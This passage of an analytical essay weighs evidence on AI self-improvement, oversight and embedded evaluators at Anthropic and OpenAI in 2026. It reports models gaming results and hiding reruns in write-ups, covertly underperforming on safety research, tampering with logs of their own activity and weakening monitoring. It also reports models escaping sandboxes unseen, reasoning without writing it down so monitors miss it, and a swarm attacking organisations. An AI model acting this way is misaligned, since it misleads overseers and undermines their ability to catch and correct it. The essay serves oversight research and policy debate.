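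Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, would make this easier. The AI Security Institute found that recent ones matched the hacking ability of closed frontier models released four to seven months earlier. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in early September, so if that gap holds, an open-weight model will match its hacking ability between January and April 2027. No single company could switch off every copy of the open-weight model. The gap may not hold, since the institute warns that its measurements do not predict whether open-weight models will repeat the most recent jumps in frontier models' ability.

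There is good evidence for the parts of Amodei's forecast about misbehaviour and breaking into protected networks, but little evidence that a swarm could spread across the whole internet or keep its hold once people fought back. A takeover of the entire internet as early as March 2027 looks unlikely. A misaligned swarm that breaks into hundreds of organisations before anyone stops it is much more plausible, and it could be very expensive even if it didn't last long.

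### What to look for by September 2027

The forecast is about what a swarm *could* do, so a year without a giant botnet would not refute it. Another perfect score on an undefended network would not confirm it either, since GPT-6.2 Astra has already achieved one. The most informative experiment would release a swarm, with its safeguards off, on an isolated network of many differently built systems staffed by defenders who have AI of their own. Zero Energy included neither that variety of systems nor such defenders.

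If the swarm spread to most of the systems and kept coming back after defenders removed it, the forecast would look much more plausible. If the strongest models of September 2027 could break into individual systems but kept losing access within days, even with plenty of time and money, Amodei would have been wrong at least about the timing.

That experiment would test only what a swarm can do when researchers tell it to attack. Researchers could test whether a swarm would attack unasked by giving large groups of agents impossible tasks, a way to communicate and an apparent way out of the test environment, then counting how often the groups attack something outside their task. If newer models reliably stopped and reported that the task was impossible, a swarm like the one in July would be much less likely to form, however well the models could hack.

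Among real incidents, the clearest support for Amodei would be a swarm that attacked without anyone telling it to, compromised many organisations, and was still active weeks after they began removing it. If a criminal gang built a large botnet with AI, that would show that the capability exists, but not that misaligned agents would use it on their own. If agents break out again and companies catch them within hours, that would count against the part of the forecast about persistence, even though it would confirm that the agents still misbehave.

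## Whether AI progress is outrunning oversight

When Amodei warns that recursive self-improvement could outrun people's ability to understand and control AI, he is comparing the speed of AI progress with the speed at which oversight improves. Fast progress is a problem only if oversight doesn't keep up, and even slow progress can be a problem if oversight is getting worse. Researchers have measured the speed of progress in several ways, but for oversight they mostly have before-and-after comparisons of whether a safeguard works better or worse on new models than on old ones.

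### How much of the research Claude leads

Anthropic estimates that Claude led 26 percent of the company's AI research and development in August 2026, up from less than 1 percent in February. It published the estimate in September in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, along with measures of how well it oversees its agents and how it divides its computing power.

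The term "led" is based on a scale by the research group Epoch AI. Yang Chen explains in *Claude已“主导”Anthropic 26% AI研发工作* that AI leads a piece of work when it does most of it while a person gives high-level instructions and supervises. Claude at least collaborated on more than 90 percent of the work but was not fully autonomous on any of it.

Anthropic used its own models to rate the work, and their ratings may have been too generous. If the same models rated both months, this bias would have inflated both figures, so the rise is easier to believe than the exact level. Benjamin Todd, a co-founder of the careers charity 80,000 Hours, extrapolates from the trend and expects Claude to lead Anthropic's research by mid-2027. He thinks near-full automation by the end of that year is plausible, as Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. But the trend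 covers only six months, and the work that people still lead may be the hardest to automate.

Even if the 26 percent figure is accurate, it measures the share of work handed over, not how much faster the work gets done. If the other 74 percent determines how long the work takes, handing over that share may save very little time.

### Why writing the code is different from speeding up progress

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that by May, Claude was writing more than 80 percent of the code the company added to its codebase. Anthropic also reports an eightfold increase in code per engineer, but warns that this is "almost certainly an overstatement" of the gain in productivity because it measures quantity, not quality. In a 2025 post, Redwood Research guessed that engineers whose AI wrote 90 percent of their code would still be less than twice as productive, since AI makes it easy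 to produce code of little value.

Writing code is also only one part of building a model. If it takes up half of a project's time and AI makes it instantaneous, the company goes only twice as fast, because the other half takes as long as before. That half may include a training run that takes a month however good the programmers are.

Anthropic expects human review to become the bottleneck if engineers cannot review code as quickly as Claude writes it. A company in a hurry can remove that bottleneck by reviewing less or by letting AI do the reviewing, but both speed up progress by reducing human oversight. Anthropic already has Claude check every proposed change. When the company tested this reviewer on old code, it found that Claude would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on the Claude website. That makes it a useful addition to human review but a poor replacement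 for it.

In March, Anthropic also asked 130 of its research staff how much more they produced with Claude Mythos Preview than they would with no AI. The median answer was about four times as much, which the company thinks is somewhat too high. People disagree about how much this speeds up AI progress. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* quotes an Anthropic estimate that progress would double only if the gain were about ten times larger than the one it observed, or roughly fortyfold. The post's author guesses that people working five times as fast would be enough to double it.

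If progress rises as a fixed power of the speed at which people work, Anthropic's estimate implies an exponent of about 0.19 and Redwood's an exponent of about 0.43. If employees correctly report working four times as fast, progress would then speed up by a factor of 1.3 on Anthropic's estimate and 1.8 on Redwood's. In its August risk report, Anthropic said that AI had made its research significantly faster, but that it did not yet believe the research was moving twice as fast, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026).

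### Whether AI can do the research alone

In October, Epoch AI published *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026), which reports a test of whether AI agents could invent a training method as good as one that people had recently invented. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 each got 3,000 hours of GPU time and a strong existing method to improve on. They had no internet access and had never seen the paper on the human-invented method, in which a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes.

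GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15 percent of the human method's gain, or 35 percent if you ignore how much its method slowed training. Fable 5 achieved 2 percent, which is effectively no improvement (Owen, 2026). GPT-6 Astra and Fable 5.1 came out while Epoch was finishing the study. Both had apparently been trained on the paper, but they still could not match its result.

Both original models also inflated their results by rerunning almost identical experiments until chance produced a better score. Their own reasoning shows that they knew this was misleading. Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints", and Sol's write-up left its reruns out. A company that relied on such write-ups would overestimate its progress, but checking them all would take up much of the time that AI had saved.

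Other tests had similar results. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (July 2026), Kirgis and colleagues gave agents two research questions whose answers nobody had published. The agents did all the engineering, but the researchers who originally worked on the questions rejected both results. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (November 2026), Hong tested six models on tasks from Epoch's own work, and none met the standard Epoch expects of an employee.

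Anthropic reasonably replies that AI seldom advances through great ideas. Researchers mostly make something bigger, see what breaks, fix it and try again, and Claude is very good at that. In one of the company's regular tests, a model tries to make a small training program run faster. Claude Opus 4 made it about 3 times as fast in May 2025, and by April 2026 Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it 4 times as fast.

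The failures in Epoch's test are therefore strong evidence that AI could not yet replace the researchers, but they don't establish much about how far it helps them. Amodei's argument depends only on AI helping researchers, because a team that finishes its experiments in a tenth of the time will learn faster even if it has to think of every experiment itself.

### How fast the models are improving

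The most direct evidence comes from METR, which spent 11 weeks between August and October studying how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. It reviewed internal data on released and unreleased models and interviewed about 15 Anthropic employees. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports METR's finding that, on well-defined tasks, Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before. METR is confident that faster growth in computing power does not explain this, and it tentatively credits AI with about 80 percent of the current acceleration.

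The estimate is uncertain, ranging from 1.1 to 2.9 times the earlier pace depending on how METR analyses the benchmarks, and it falls to 1.4 when METR includes other companies' models. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers go faster, so readers cannot check it. METR adds that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations. In the assessment's favour, Mowshowitz points out that METR's team had not expected to find a substantial acceleration.

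The timing only partly fits Amodei's account. METR's comparison puts the change in October 2025 rather than summer 2026, although METR thinks causes other than AI assistance mattered more at first. Mowshowitz notes that someone who looked only at public models could see a steady rate of progress with one jump, at Mythos. The acceleration is clear only when the models Anthropic had not released are included, so outsiders had good reason to doubt Amodei in September, even though his own belief was well founded.

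Progress has also sped up before without AI doing the research. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* found that the best score on Epoch's capabilities index began rising almost twice as fast in April 2024, around the time companies turned to reasoning models and reinforcement learning. So progress doubling in speed does not by itself show that AI has begun to improve itself, and METR's case that it has depends on having ruled out other causes with data the public cannot see.

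Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* found the acceleration mainly in programming and mathematics, where computers can check the answers, so companies can train models on millions of attempts. METR's evidence also comes largely from tasks with clear answers. If the methods that speed up progress work best where checking is easy, they may speed up safety research less, because its results are harder to check.

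### Monitoring is getting harder

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) has the best evidence that one safeguard, monitoring, is weakening. Companies commonly use one AI model to monitor another's actions, written reasoning or both, and to stop it before it does harm. AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) defines monitorability as how well people can tell what a system is doing and whether it is working as intended. On 2 December, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) reported in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* that many of the properties that make this possible are weakening, "some faster than we anticipated".

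One of these properties is that models have needed to write down their reasoning to solve hard problems. The institute tested models on mathematics problems without letting them write out any working. Earlier models could solve problems that would take a strong student up to about 6 minutes, as the Chinese news site ifeng explains in *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026). GPT-6 Astra solved problems that would take the student about 40 minutes. A monitor that reads a model's written reasoning can't detect a plan the model works out without writing anything.

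Recent models are also better at leaving something out of their written reasoning when researchers tell them to, though they struggle to keep this up over tens of thousands of words. The institute does not know how often models do this without instructions.

In another experiment, the institute told models to escape from simulated sandboxes while a monitor watched their actions but could not read their reasoning. In the weakest sandbox, Claude Mythos 5.2 escaped without raising an alarm in 45 percent of the runs in which it tried. An unnamed newer model, which the institute calls DERWENT, did so in 32 percent, and no earlier model had reached 15 percent.

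These figures exclude runs in which a model refused, and Mythos 5.2 refused in 64 percent of its runs, even though the institute tested a version without safeguards. If it refused equally often in every sandbox, it escaped the weakest one unnoticed in about 16 percent of all its runs there. The monitor also caught nearly all the escapes that required the most complicated actions. The experiment is therefore good evidence that Mythos 5.2 can evade a simple monitor, but its frequent refusals suggest that it often would not try.

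The companies have found similar problems themselves. Google DeepMind acknowledges that Gemini 4 Argon is harder to monitor than its predecessors, and OpenAI reports a significant decline in monitorability for GPT-6 Astra. Some of OpenAI's agents tried to tamper with records of their own activity and weaken the company's internal monitoring. Their written reasoning revealed these attempts, and METR found no evidence that agents had falsified that reasoning.

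AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) establishes the lag in monitoring by comparing old and new models and finding that misbehaviour is harder to catch in the new ones. This is true both of reading a model's reasoning and of watching its actions. Companies can combine the two methods and add ordinary computer security, and the institute still considers monitoring useful, especially for misbehaviour that takes a long time to plan. But the decline is serious, the institute explains, because developers cannot yet guarantee that their models will behave as intended and so depend more heavily on catching the ones that don't.

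Anthropic's own statistics are not enough to determine whether AI progress is outrunning oversight. In August it had about 30,000 agents doing research and engineering at any one time, and its monitors blocked about 0.002 percent of more than a billion decisions, or over 20,000. Yang notes that this percentage does not measure how often the agents made errors or behaved dangerously. It could be low because the agents behaved well or because the monitors missed most of what the agents did wrong.

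### Whether AI helps safety research as much

Oversight could keep up if AI accelerated safety research as much as everything else. In November, OpenAI published evidence that one of its models did not. Its *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks* reports that GPT-6 Astra did worse work on some safety research without telling anyone. Staff had seen the model abandon working solutions and invent obstacles. OpenAI then gave it matched coding tasks, describing some as safety research and others as capabilities research. GPT-6 Astra completed about 10 percent of the graded items on the tasks described as safety research and about 16 percent on the others.

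That gap probably doesn't hold throughout a company's work, but if it did, safety researchers would get about three eighths less out of the model than their colleagues. The drop coincided with the model's ethical doubts, and many of the tasks might trouble a person too, such as teaching models to evade monitors. OpenAI thinks an open refusal would arguably have been right for many of them. GPT-5.6 Sol showed essentially no gap, so this is not an old problem that grows steadily with capability.

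The concealment is more worrying than the lost work. OpenAI's monitors mostly missed it, and a safety team that doesn't know its assistant is holding back may conclude that a promising idea has failed. The gap grew during reinforcement learning, but OpenAI could not find the exact cause.

AI can also greatly help safety research. In April, Anthropic asked a group of Claude agents whether a weak model can reliably supervise a stronger one. It scored the answers by how much of the gap they closed between what the weak supervisor could achieve alone and what the strong model could achieve when trained on correct answers. Two human researchers closed about 23 percent of the gap in a week. The agents closed 97 percent in 800 hours of combined work, at a cost of about $18,000. However, people had chosen the problem and devised the scoring, and the result did not carry over cleanly to full-size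 models. The agents did well on a safety problem with a clear score, as they do on similar capability problems, but many of the hardest safety problems have no such score.

A company can also decide how much of its computing power goes to safety. In one week of July, safety work took up about 6 percent of the computing power that Anthropic used for AI research and development, and about 12 percent of the computing power behind AI-driven research. Safety experiments may need far less computing power than training a model does, so these percentages don't prove that safety is behind. But Anthropic could raise both without waiting for a discovery.

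AI plausibly speeds up capabilities research more than safety research, but OpenAI has found this in only one model and on selected tasks.

### Evaluations depend on models staying weak

On 20 October, in its *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, METR assessed the low estimate of risk in Anthropic's August report. METR's best guess was that the estimate was right, but mainly because Anthropic's models were not yet capable enough to do such harm, and less because of the company's safeguards and alignment training.

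That reason stops applying as the models improve. METR called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and it was not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk if there were one. After seeing examples that Anthropic withheld from the public, METR also thought the company's monitoring was weaker than the published evidence suggested. Mowshowitz reports that Paul Christiano has the same concern about the whole industry and thinks risk assessment is probably not mature enough to detect when things start to go wrong.

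Evaluators also find it harder to tell how capable a model is. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) make this point in the title of a November post, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure*. METR could say only that Mythos Preview could work for at least 16 hours, near the limit of what METR's tasks could measure. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded every time in the UK institute's hardest hacking test, so the test can no longer show how much better the next model is.

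Harder tests take longer to make. METR measures a model by the length of the tasks it can complete, which it determines by timing people on the same tasks. *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* calculates that timing two people on each of 50 new 32-hour tasks would take 3,200 hours of specialist work and could easily cost more than a million dollars.

According to Anthropic, the length of task that models can complete doubles about every four months, down from every seven. To keep up, tests would need tasks eight times as long after a year, or 256 hours each. Those tests would cost perhaps $8 million, which a frontier company could easily afford. But a person working 40 hours a week needs more than six weeks to finish a 256-hour task, however many people the company hires, and by then it may have a better model to test.

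This lag is also well established, at least for tests that rely on timing people. Evaluators may find cheaper tests that work as well. Until they do, they can confirm that a model is very capable but can't tell where its abilities end. The kind of checkpoint Amodei wants would depend on knowing those limits.

### Security and misuse

The evidence on misuse is much thinner. In his essay, Amodei cites Anthropic's September threat report as evidence of the danger that people will use AI for cyberattacks and bioterrorism. On the day the essay appeared, Wallstreetcn carried a report that Yemen's Houthi movement had used Claude Code in place of engineers to develop missiles, and that Anthropic had blocked the accounts. Such cases show that dangerous people use the models and that Anthropic catches some of them. Judging whether misuse is outrunning the company's defences would also require knowing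 what share of these people it misses and whether that share is growing, which a list of blocked accounts can't reveal.

In *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, Anthropic admitted that it had filtered training environments poorly. Nothing in its account suggests that filtering had become harder, so this was a mistake rather than a case of oversight falling behind AI progress.

The UK institute's experience suggests that organisations can repair faults of this sort quickly. After agents in one of its own hacking tests acted against real people, it paused its riskiest tests, tightened the agents' internet access, began monitoring tests as they ran, and reconsidered how it designs them. By 1 October it was able to resume most of its evaluations, according to AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026). This supports the view that safeguards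 can catch up, but it also supports pacing, because the institute stopped its most dangerous work while it made the repairs.

Defending everyone else's software is harder. Anthropic reports that in the first weeks of Project Glasswing, Mythos Preview found more than 10,000 serious vulnerabilities in the world's most important systems. The difficulty had already shifted from finding flaws to fixing them fast enough. Anthropic's description suggests that fixes are falling behind discoveries, but the company does not say how many flaws had been fixed, so the size of the gap is unknown.

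### Models that cheat less

Alignment does not always get worse as models get stronger. In early December, the security company Gray Swan launched its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which compares how often AI agents cheat in 25 scenarios.

| Model | Developer | Runs in which it cheated |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google | 8.0% |
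| Grok 4.7 | xAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 62.8% |

GPT-6.2 Astra, one of the strongest models available, cheated least of the models in the table. The worst model cheated almost 80 times as often. Since several companies have brought the rate below 10 percent, the others could presumably do much better with existing methods, though it may take more effort. These results also weaken Amodei's assumption that more capable agents will be about as misaligned as those that attacked Hugging Face.

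The tracker compares models at one moment, so it cannot establish a trend, and a low score may be partly an effect of being tested. In 96 percent of runs in one of the UK institute's pre-release tests, Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether someone was evaluating it. OpenAI has found that its agents write down much less of their reasoning when they know a monitor is watching. Cheating is only one kind of misbehaviour, and a model that rarely cheats might still do poor work on purpose, as GPT-6 Astra did.

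### A fair common measure

AI progress and oversight share no unit of measurement, and progress hardly has one of its own. Gregory Lewis (2026) argues in *General capability and capabilities generally have no good y-axis* that benchmarks can rank one model above another but can't measure how much better it is. One extra point may reflect a small gain in ability or an enormous one. If Lewis is right, even METR's "twice as fast" depends on the choice of scale, and nobody can calculate the difference between the speed of progress and the speed of oversight.

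A company deciding whether to go ahead, however, only needs to know whether its overseers can cope with the next model. Under Jakub Pachocki's proposal, for example, as Kaplan describes it, each company would commit not to cross a limit on capability until its ability to understand and monitor AI had reached a particular milestone. Ranking models is enough for such a rule, so Lewis's objection does little to weaken it. The difficulty is in choosing the milestone.

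A good test of oversight would test the model and its overseers together. Outside evaluators would tell each new model to attempt a fixed set of forbidden actions without getting caught, as the UK institute did with its sandboxes. The company would use its best monitors to try to catch the model. The evaluators would then publish how often the model refused to try and what share of its attempts the company caught. Telling the model to misbehave reduces the problem of models behaving well because they suspect a test, though a model could still fail on purpose to hide its abilities.

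The evaluators would also have to hold the rate of false alarms constant, because a monitor that stops everything will catch every attack. They would need to do the same for the amount of human attention per agent. If the same 100 people had to supervise 30,000 agents instead of 3,000, each agent would get a tenth as much attention, and oversight would be worse even if the monitors were as good as before.

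A company could then promise to use a new model for its own research only if the company catches at least as large a share of the attempts as it did with the previous model. Claude Mythos 5.2 would fail that condition with only a simple monitor on its actions and the weakest sandbox. Anthropic might still meet the condition by also reading the model's reasoning and using a stronger sandbox, if these catch enough of the escapes that the simple monitor missed.

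## What Anthropic and OpenAI did on their own

By the end of November 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI had both given outside evaluators access, and Anthropic had also postponed training its next model. No law required this. Both had signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, in which companies pledged to work with outside auditors or evaluators, but each negotiated its own terms. Their actions are the best evidence so far of how much a company can achieve before its rivals agree to slow down.

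### METR at Anthropic

Anthropic carried out the first of Amodei's three steps about a month after he promised it. On 15 October it announced that METR staff had started work in its offices. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that there are six of them and that they can use internal tools much as Anthropic's own risk-assessment teams do. METR may publish what it finds, and Anthropic cannot veto a report. Anthropic can require redactions only within set categories of sensitive information, but it decides which passages belong in them.

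Anthropic says it cannot publish everything relevant to its safety work because some of it would help criminals or competitors. It therefore lets evaluators see the evidence and publish their conclusions. It also works with SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, and the consulting firm Accenture, which both have less access and narrower publishing rights than METR. It is in early talks with Hugging Face.

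METR published two reports on Anthropic on 5 November. It began the work in August, before the six moved in, but it already had extensive access to private data, so the reports give some idea of how useful such access is.

One was the study of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research, from which Anthropic cut most of the evidence that METR found most informative. METR could still publish a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss, although some redactions were hard to describe without revealing what they covered. For these reports, Anthropic had the right to cut anything that was not already public. The October categories are narrower on paper, but they include commercial sensitivity. Anthropic said it made the cuts to avoid helping other developers go faster, so it could probably have made many of the same cuts under the new terms.

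The other was METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from Anthropic's mid-July models was low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

The private version of the risk report was also less reassuring than the public one. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares the two. Anthropic wrote publicly that AI was not yet making its research twice as fast, but its central estimate in the private version was a speedup of just under two times. The company thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but said the true speedup could plausibly exceed two. METR calculated from the private data that one of Anthropic's indicators implied a speedup of 1.97 times, and suggested that "roughly two" would have told readers more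 than "less than two".

The public statement matched Anthropic's best estimate but omitted how close that estimate was to the threshold. Only someone who had read both versions could have noticed the omission, so the access was useful even though Anthropic withheld much of the evidence.

### OpenAI's four assessors

Sam Altman had promised in September that OpenAI would give evaluators employee-like access too. On 16 November the company announced agreements with four organisations, each with its own subject:

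- Apollo Research will have six people at OpenAI for four months. They will investigate whether models try to subvert the controls on themselves or their successors, and whether the company would be able to detect it.
- METR will look for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run to date, including failures that the company's own tests and monitors missed. It has also reached a preliminary agreement to assess the monitors themselves.
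- Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, has six weeks from early December to find out how well OpenAI's alignment tests catch deception, manipulation and cheating.
- Goodfire, an interpretability company, will analyse what happens inside models during training, mainly for the benefit of OpenAI's own researchers.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thinks the last of these looks a lot like contract work, although Goodfire will publish some findings. He also passes on a report that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire refused.

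OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* says that the assessors publish independently, but that OpenAI can redact confidential information and request delays. OpenAI cannot ask Apollo to remove findings simply for being unfavourable. Apollo can publish what it learns from employees only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it another way. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can say so publicly.

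Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* gives its terms in enough detail to compare them with METR's at Anthropic.

| | METR at Anthropic | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Who pays | METR takes no cash from AI companies but accepts free use of their models | Transluce takes no payment; OpenAI covers computing, devices and workspace |
| Who can end the access | Anthropic, at any time | It ends after six weeks, and OpenAI decides on any request for more access |
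| What the evaluators see | About as much as Anthropic's own risk-assessment teams | A handful of models with their full written reasoning, selected alignment tests, and transcripts of earlier runs |
| What they may publish | Their findings, less any redactions Anthropic requires | Findings about released models only, less redactions |

The restriction to released models is a serious weakness because the model that led the attack on Hugging Face was internal, and Transluce could not publish results about such a model under these terms. Transluce will give its complete findings to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, so someone outside management will read them, but the public will not.

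Several safety researchers told NPR that the programme falls far short of Altman's promise (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026). Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, complained that only two of the four assessors seem to be allowed to talk to employees, and that none can read staff Slack messages. Apollo's team has a list of approved employees. If anyone else approaches the team, Apollo must involve OpenAI before the conversation becomes substantive.

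Her complaint about Slack is a good one. Before the Hugging Face attack, one group of OpenAI's staff had noticed the agents' message board, and another had wiped it without recognising it. Evaluators reading the company's internal messages might have connected the two events, but this would have been less likely if they could see only the models, the tests and the people on a list.

OpenAI replied that embedded evaluation has no standards yet, that assessors can ask to speak to people who are not on the list, and that it expects to deepen the arrangements over time. It has already agreed with Transluce to plan a fuller assessment for early 2027. The arrangements may deepen, but so far OpenAI has not kept Altman's promise. Transluce writes that its access is not comparable to "employee-like" access, and Mowshowitz points out that OpenAI presented the programme as fulfilling the White House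 Accord without mentioning what Altman had said.

OpenAI traced some of the July behaviour to a training run that had reinforced elaborate cheating. METR will be able to sample models from different points in OpenAI's largest run, along with records of what they did and what the monitors flagged, and it will set its own priorities within that run. Although this access is narrow, it gives an outsider the best chance of finding the same habits if they are developing again.

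### Whether the evaluators can stand up to the companies

Dave Karpf and the blogger SE Gyges attacked the idea of embedded evaluators in the week after Amodei's September essay, before either company had announced its terms. They object mainly to his comparison of these evaluators to bank supervisors, who have legal authority. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, writes that Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has, and that METR's staff know the company can remove them.

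Under the October terms, Anthropic could still expel METR. Doing so would do Anthropic some harm, because it is preparing to sell shares and investors would ask what METR had found. That gives METR some protection against losing its access over an embarrassing report, but less against quieter pressure, such as slow answers to data requests. Only a law could compel Anthropic to keep its evaluators. The company has promised a proposal by 15 December on how governments could support evaluators, including their funding, access and independence.

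Karpf thinks the closest precedent is Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that approved Enron's accounts before the energy company collapsed in a fraud scandal in 2001. He concludes that industry captures independent monitors when the government does not enforce the rules. The example fits his conclusion poorly, because American law already required Enron, as a listed company, to hire an outside auditor. A large part of the problem was that Enron chose Andersen and paid it, for consulting as well as for audits.

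METR takes no fees, which removes one of those faults, but Anthropic chose METR. OpenAI also chose its assessors, and it must approve each Transluce employee who works at OpenAI. Anthropic's June policy framework would require evaluators to have no financial ties to the developer, and it proposes a system for rating and assigning them so that companies cannot pick lenient ones, The Decoder reports. A company cannot set up such a system alone, because someone else has to assign the evaluators.

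Karpf also expects badly paid evaluators to end up applying for jobs at the companies they evaluate. Bank supervisors also leave for better-paid jobs at banks, so legal force does not solve this problem. OpenAI's protocols include cooling-off periods, which normally stop people from moving straight between a company and its assessor. People also move from companies to evaluators, as Joe Benton did in August when he left Anthropic's safety team for METR, presumably for reasons other than pay.

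That kind of move supports Gyges's complaint that the two organisations are too close. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges argues that an accountant with such ties would have to withdraw from an audit. METR also accepts free use of the companies' models, which is worth a lot of money. It recently received $10 million through a RAND Corporation programme funded by Coefficient Giving, a grant-maker whose main backers are investors in Anthropic. Gyges suspects that the funders meant the money for METR all along, but admits having no proof.

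METR's conduct since Gyges wrote is the best reply to Gyges. It has called part of Anthropic's risk report far from adequate, suggested that the company's models had crossed a warning threshold, and told readers how much evidence Anthropic had removed. Gyges's claim that Amodei's comparison with bank supervisors was a "malicious lie" goes much too far. But METR agreed each time with Anthropic's main conclusion that the risk was low. It may well be right, but outsiders can't see the evidence, so they can't tell whether a less friendly evaluator would have agreed. It would help if Anthropic gave the same access to a second organisation with no social ties to its staff.

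Gyges's last objection is that METR is too small. It has about 35 employees, only some of whom evaluate models, while Anthropic has thousands. METR has since taken on work inside OpenAI too. Financial auditors check samples rather than every transaction, and METR can do the same with the help of AI, as it did when investigating the Hugging Face incident. Six people are too few to watch the roughly 30,000 agents that Anthropic runs for research and engineering, but they can check whether Anthropic's monitors work, which is a better use of their time.

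### Whether access could verify a slowdown

How well embedded evaluators could verify a slowdown depends on what a company promises.

Evaluators could easily check a promise about a particular action. If a company says it will not begin a training run before January, or will not let researchers use a new model for two weeks, evaluators can consult its schedules and computer logs. Six people with employee-like access would be enough, provided they can see all of the company's computing clusters.

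A promise to improve models at a certain speed would be much harder to check. METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before, with a range of 1.1 to 2.9. If Anthropic promised to slow down by a quarter, from 2 to 1.5, METR might be unable to tell whether it had done so, because both numbers are well inside that range. Irene Solaiman, Hugging Face's policy chief, warns that evaluators who use inconsistent methods produce results that are hard to compare. Verifying a slowdown would require comparing two periods, so evaluators would have to agree on one method before the slowdown began.

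A company might also promise to wait until a model is safe enough, as in Amodei's proposed checkpoints. Ajeya Cotra, one of the outside investigators of the Hugging Face incident, doubts that anyone can yet verify that a model is safe enough. Cotra (2026) writes in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that there are no settled methods for measuring whether an AI system would try to undermine human control, and that a good score on an alignment benchmark may only mean that training taught the model to game the benchmark. She still thinks outside evaluators are valuable, but they would be giving an expert opinion, not confirming a fact as an accountant does when checking a bank balance. If so, they should publish as much of the evidence as possible so that other experts can dispute their conclusions, and Anthropic's redactions are a bigger problem than they would be if METR were checking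 a simple fact.

OpenAI's four assessors are studying alignment, monitoring and how models work internally, but none is assigned to measure how fast the company is developing AI. The agreements with Apollo and Transluce last only months or weeks, while Amodei hopes to gain a year or two. At Anthropic, METR could already verify simple promises about what the company will and won't do, and Anthropic had made some of these promises by the end of November.

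### Six weeks without pretraining

Cotra notes that both companies had reported slowing down reinforcement learning after the summer's incidents. Amodei announced a larger delay on 30 November, in an essay he presented as a second part to September's (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*). Anthropic had put off pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pretraining is the first and largest stage of training, in which a model learns from a vast amount of text and other data.

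*Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) reproduces Amodei's explanation for the pause. Anthropic had decided that its next generation of models needed a higher standard of alignment and security than the company then had. It wanted to use the pause mainly to improve the model's alignment and to protect its weights, the files a thief would need to run a copy. Amodei wrote that no incident had prompted the decision.

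This resembles the promise to pause that Anthropic dropped in February, except that Anthropic now chooses the standard and the date itself, and could have chosen to carry on. Anthropic is also moving a significant number of researchers from capabilities to alignment and safety, as a reader points out under StanislavKrym's post. The company has stopped general releases of new frontier models until its misuse filters improve.

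Amodei calls the six-week delay "very substantial" because the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. But the AI Futures Project estimates, using its model, that the delay will postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only 2 to 3 days. Lifland adds that the model probably underestimates the effect slightly.

The result is so low because Anthropic delayed one training run but continued its research. Its staff can keep looking for better training methods in smaller experiments, with help from existing models. Pretraining in January can use whatever they have discovered since November, so the new model should be better than one trained in November. The company mainly loses six weeks of the new model's help with later research.

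A rough calculation, much simpler than the project's own model, shows how this could come to a few days. If the new AI model would have made research 6 percent faster, a six-week delay would lose the company 6 percent of 42 days' work, or about two and a half days. The loss would be larger if the new model were much better at research than the old one.

The estimate also depends on the danger being far enough off that research has time to make up for the late start. If the next model were the first dangerous one, starting its training six weeks late could postpone the danger by several weeks. But this would delay only Anthropic's model, and a rival that kept going might reach the same capability first.

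Lifland's three-day figure measures only how much later dangerous capabilities arrive, but Anthropic wanted the time to fix missing protections. If it uses the six weeks to stop somebody from stealing the model, the benefit could be far greater than that of a three-day delay in those capabilities. The public can't judge this yet because Amodei did not say which protections were missing or what would count as fixing them. METR's staff might be able to find out.

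### Fourteen days before a model helps with research

As an experiment, Anthropic will also wait 14 days before it uses each new frontier model for capabilities research. Amodei proposes that legislation require a wait of 60 to 90 days at first, and let an agency make it much longer.

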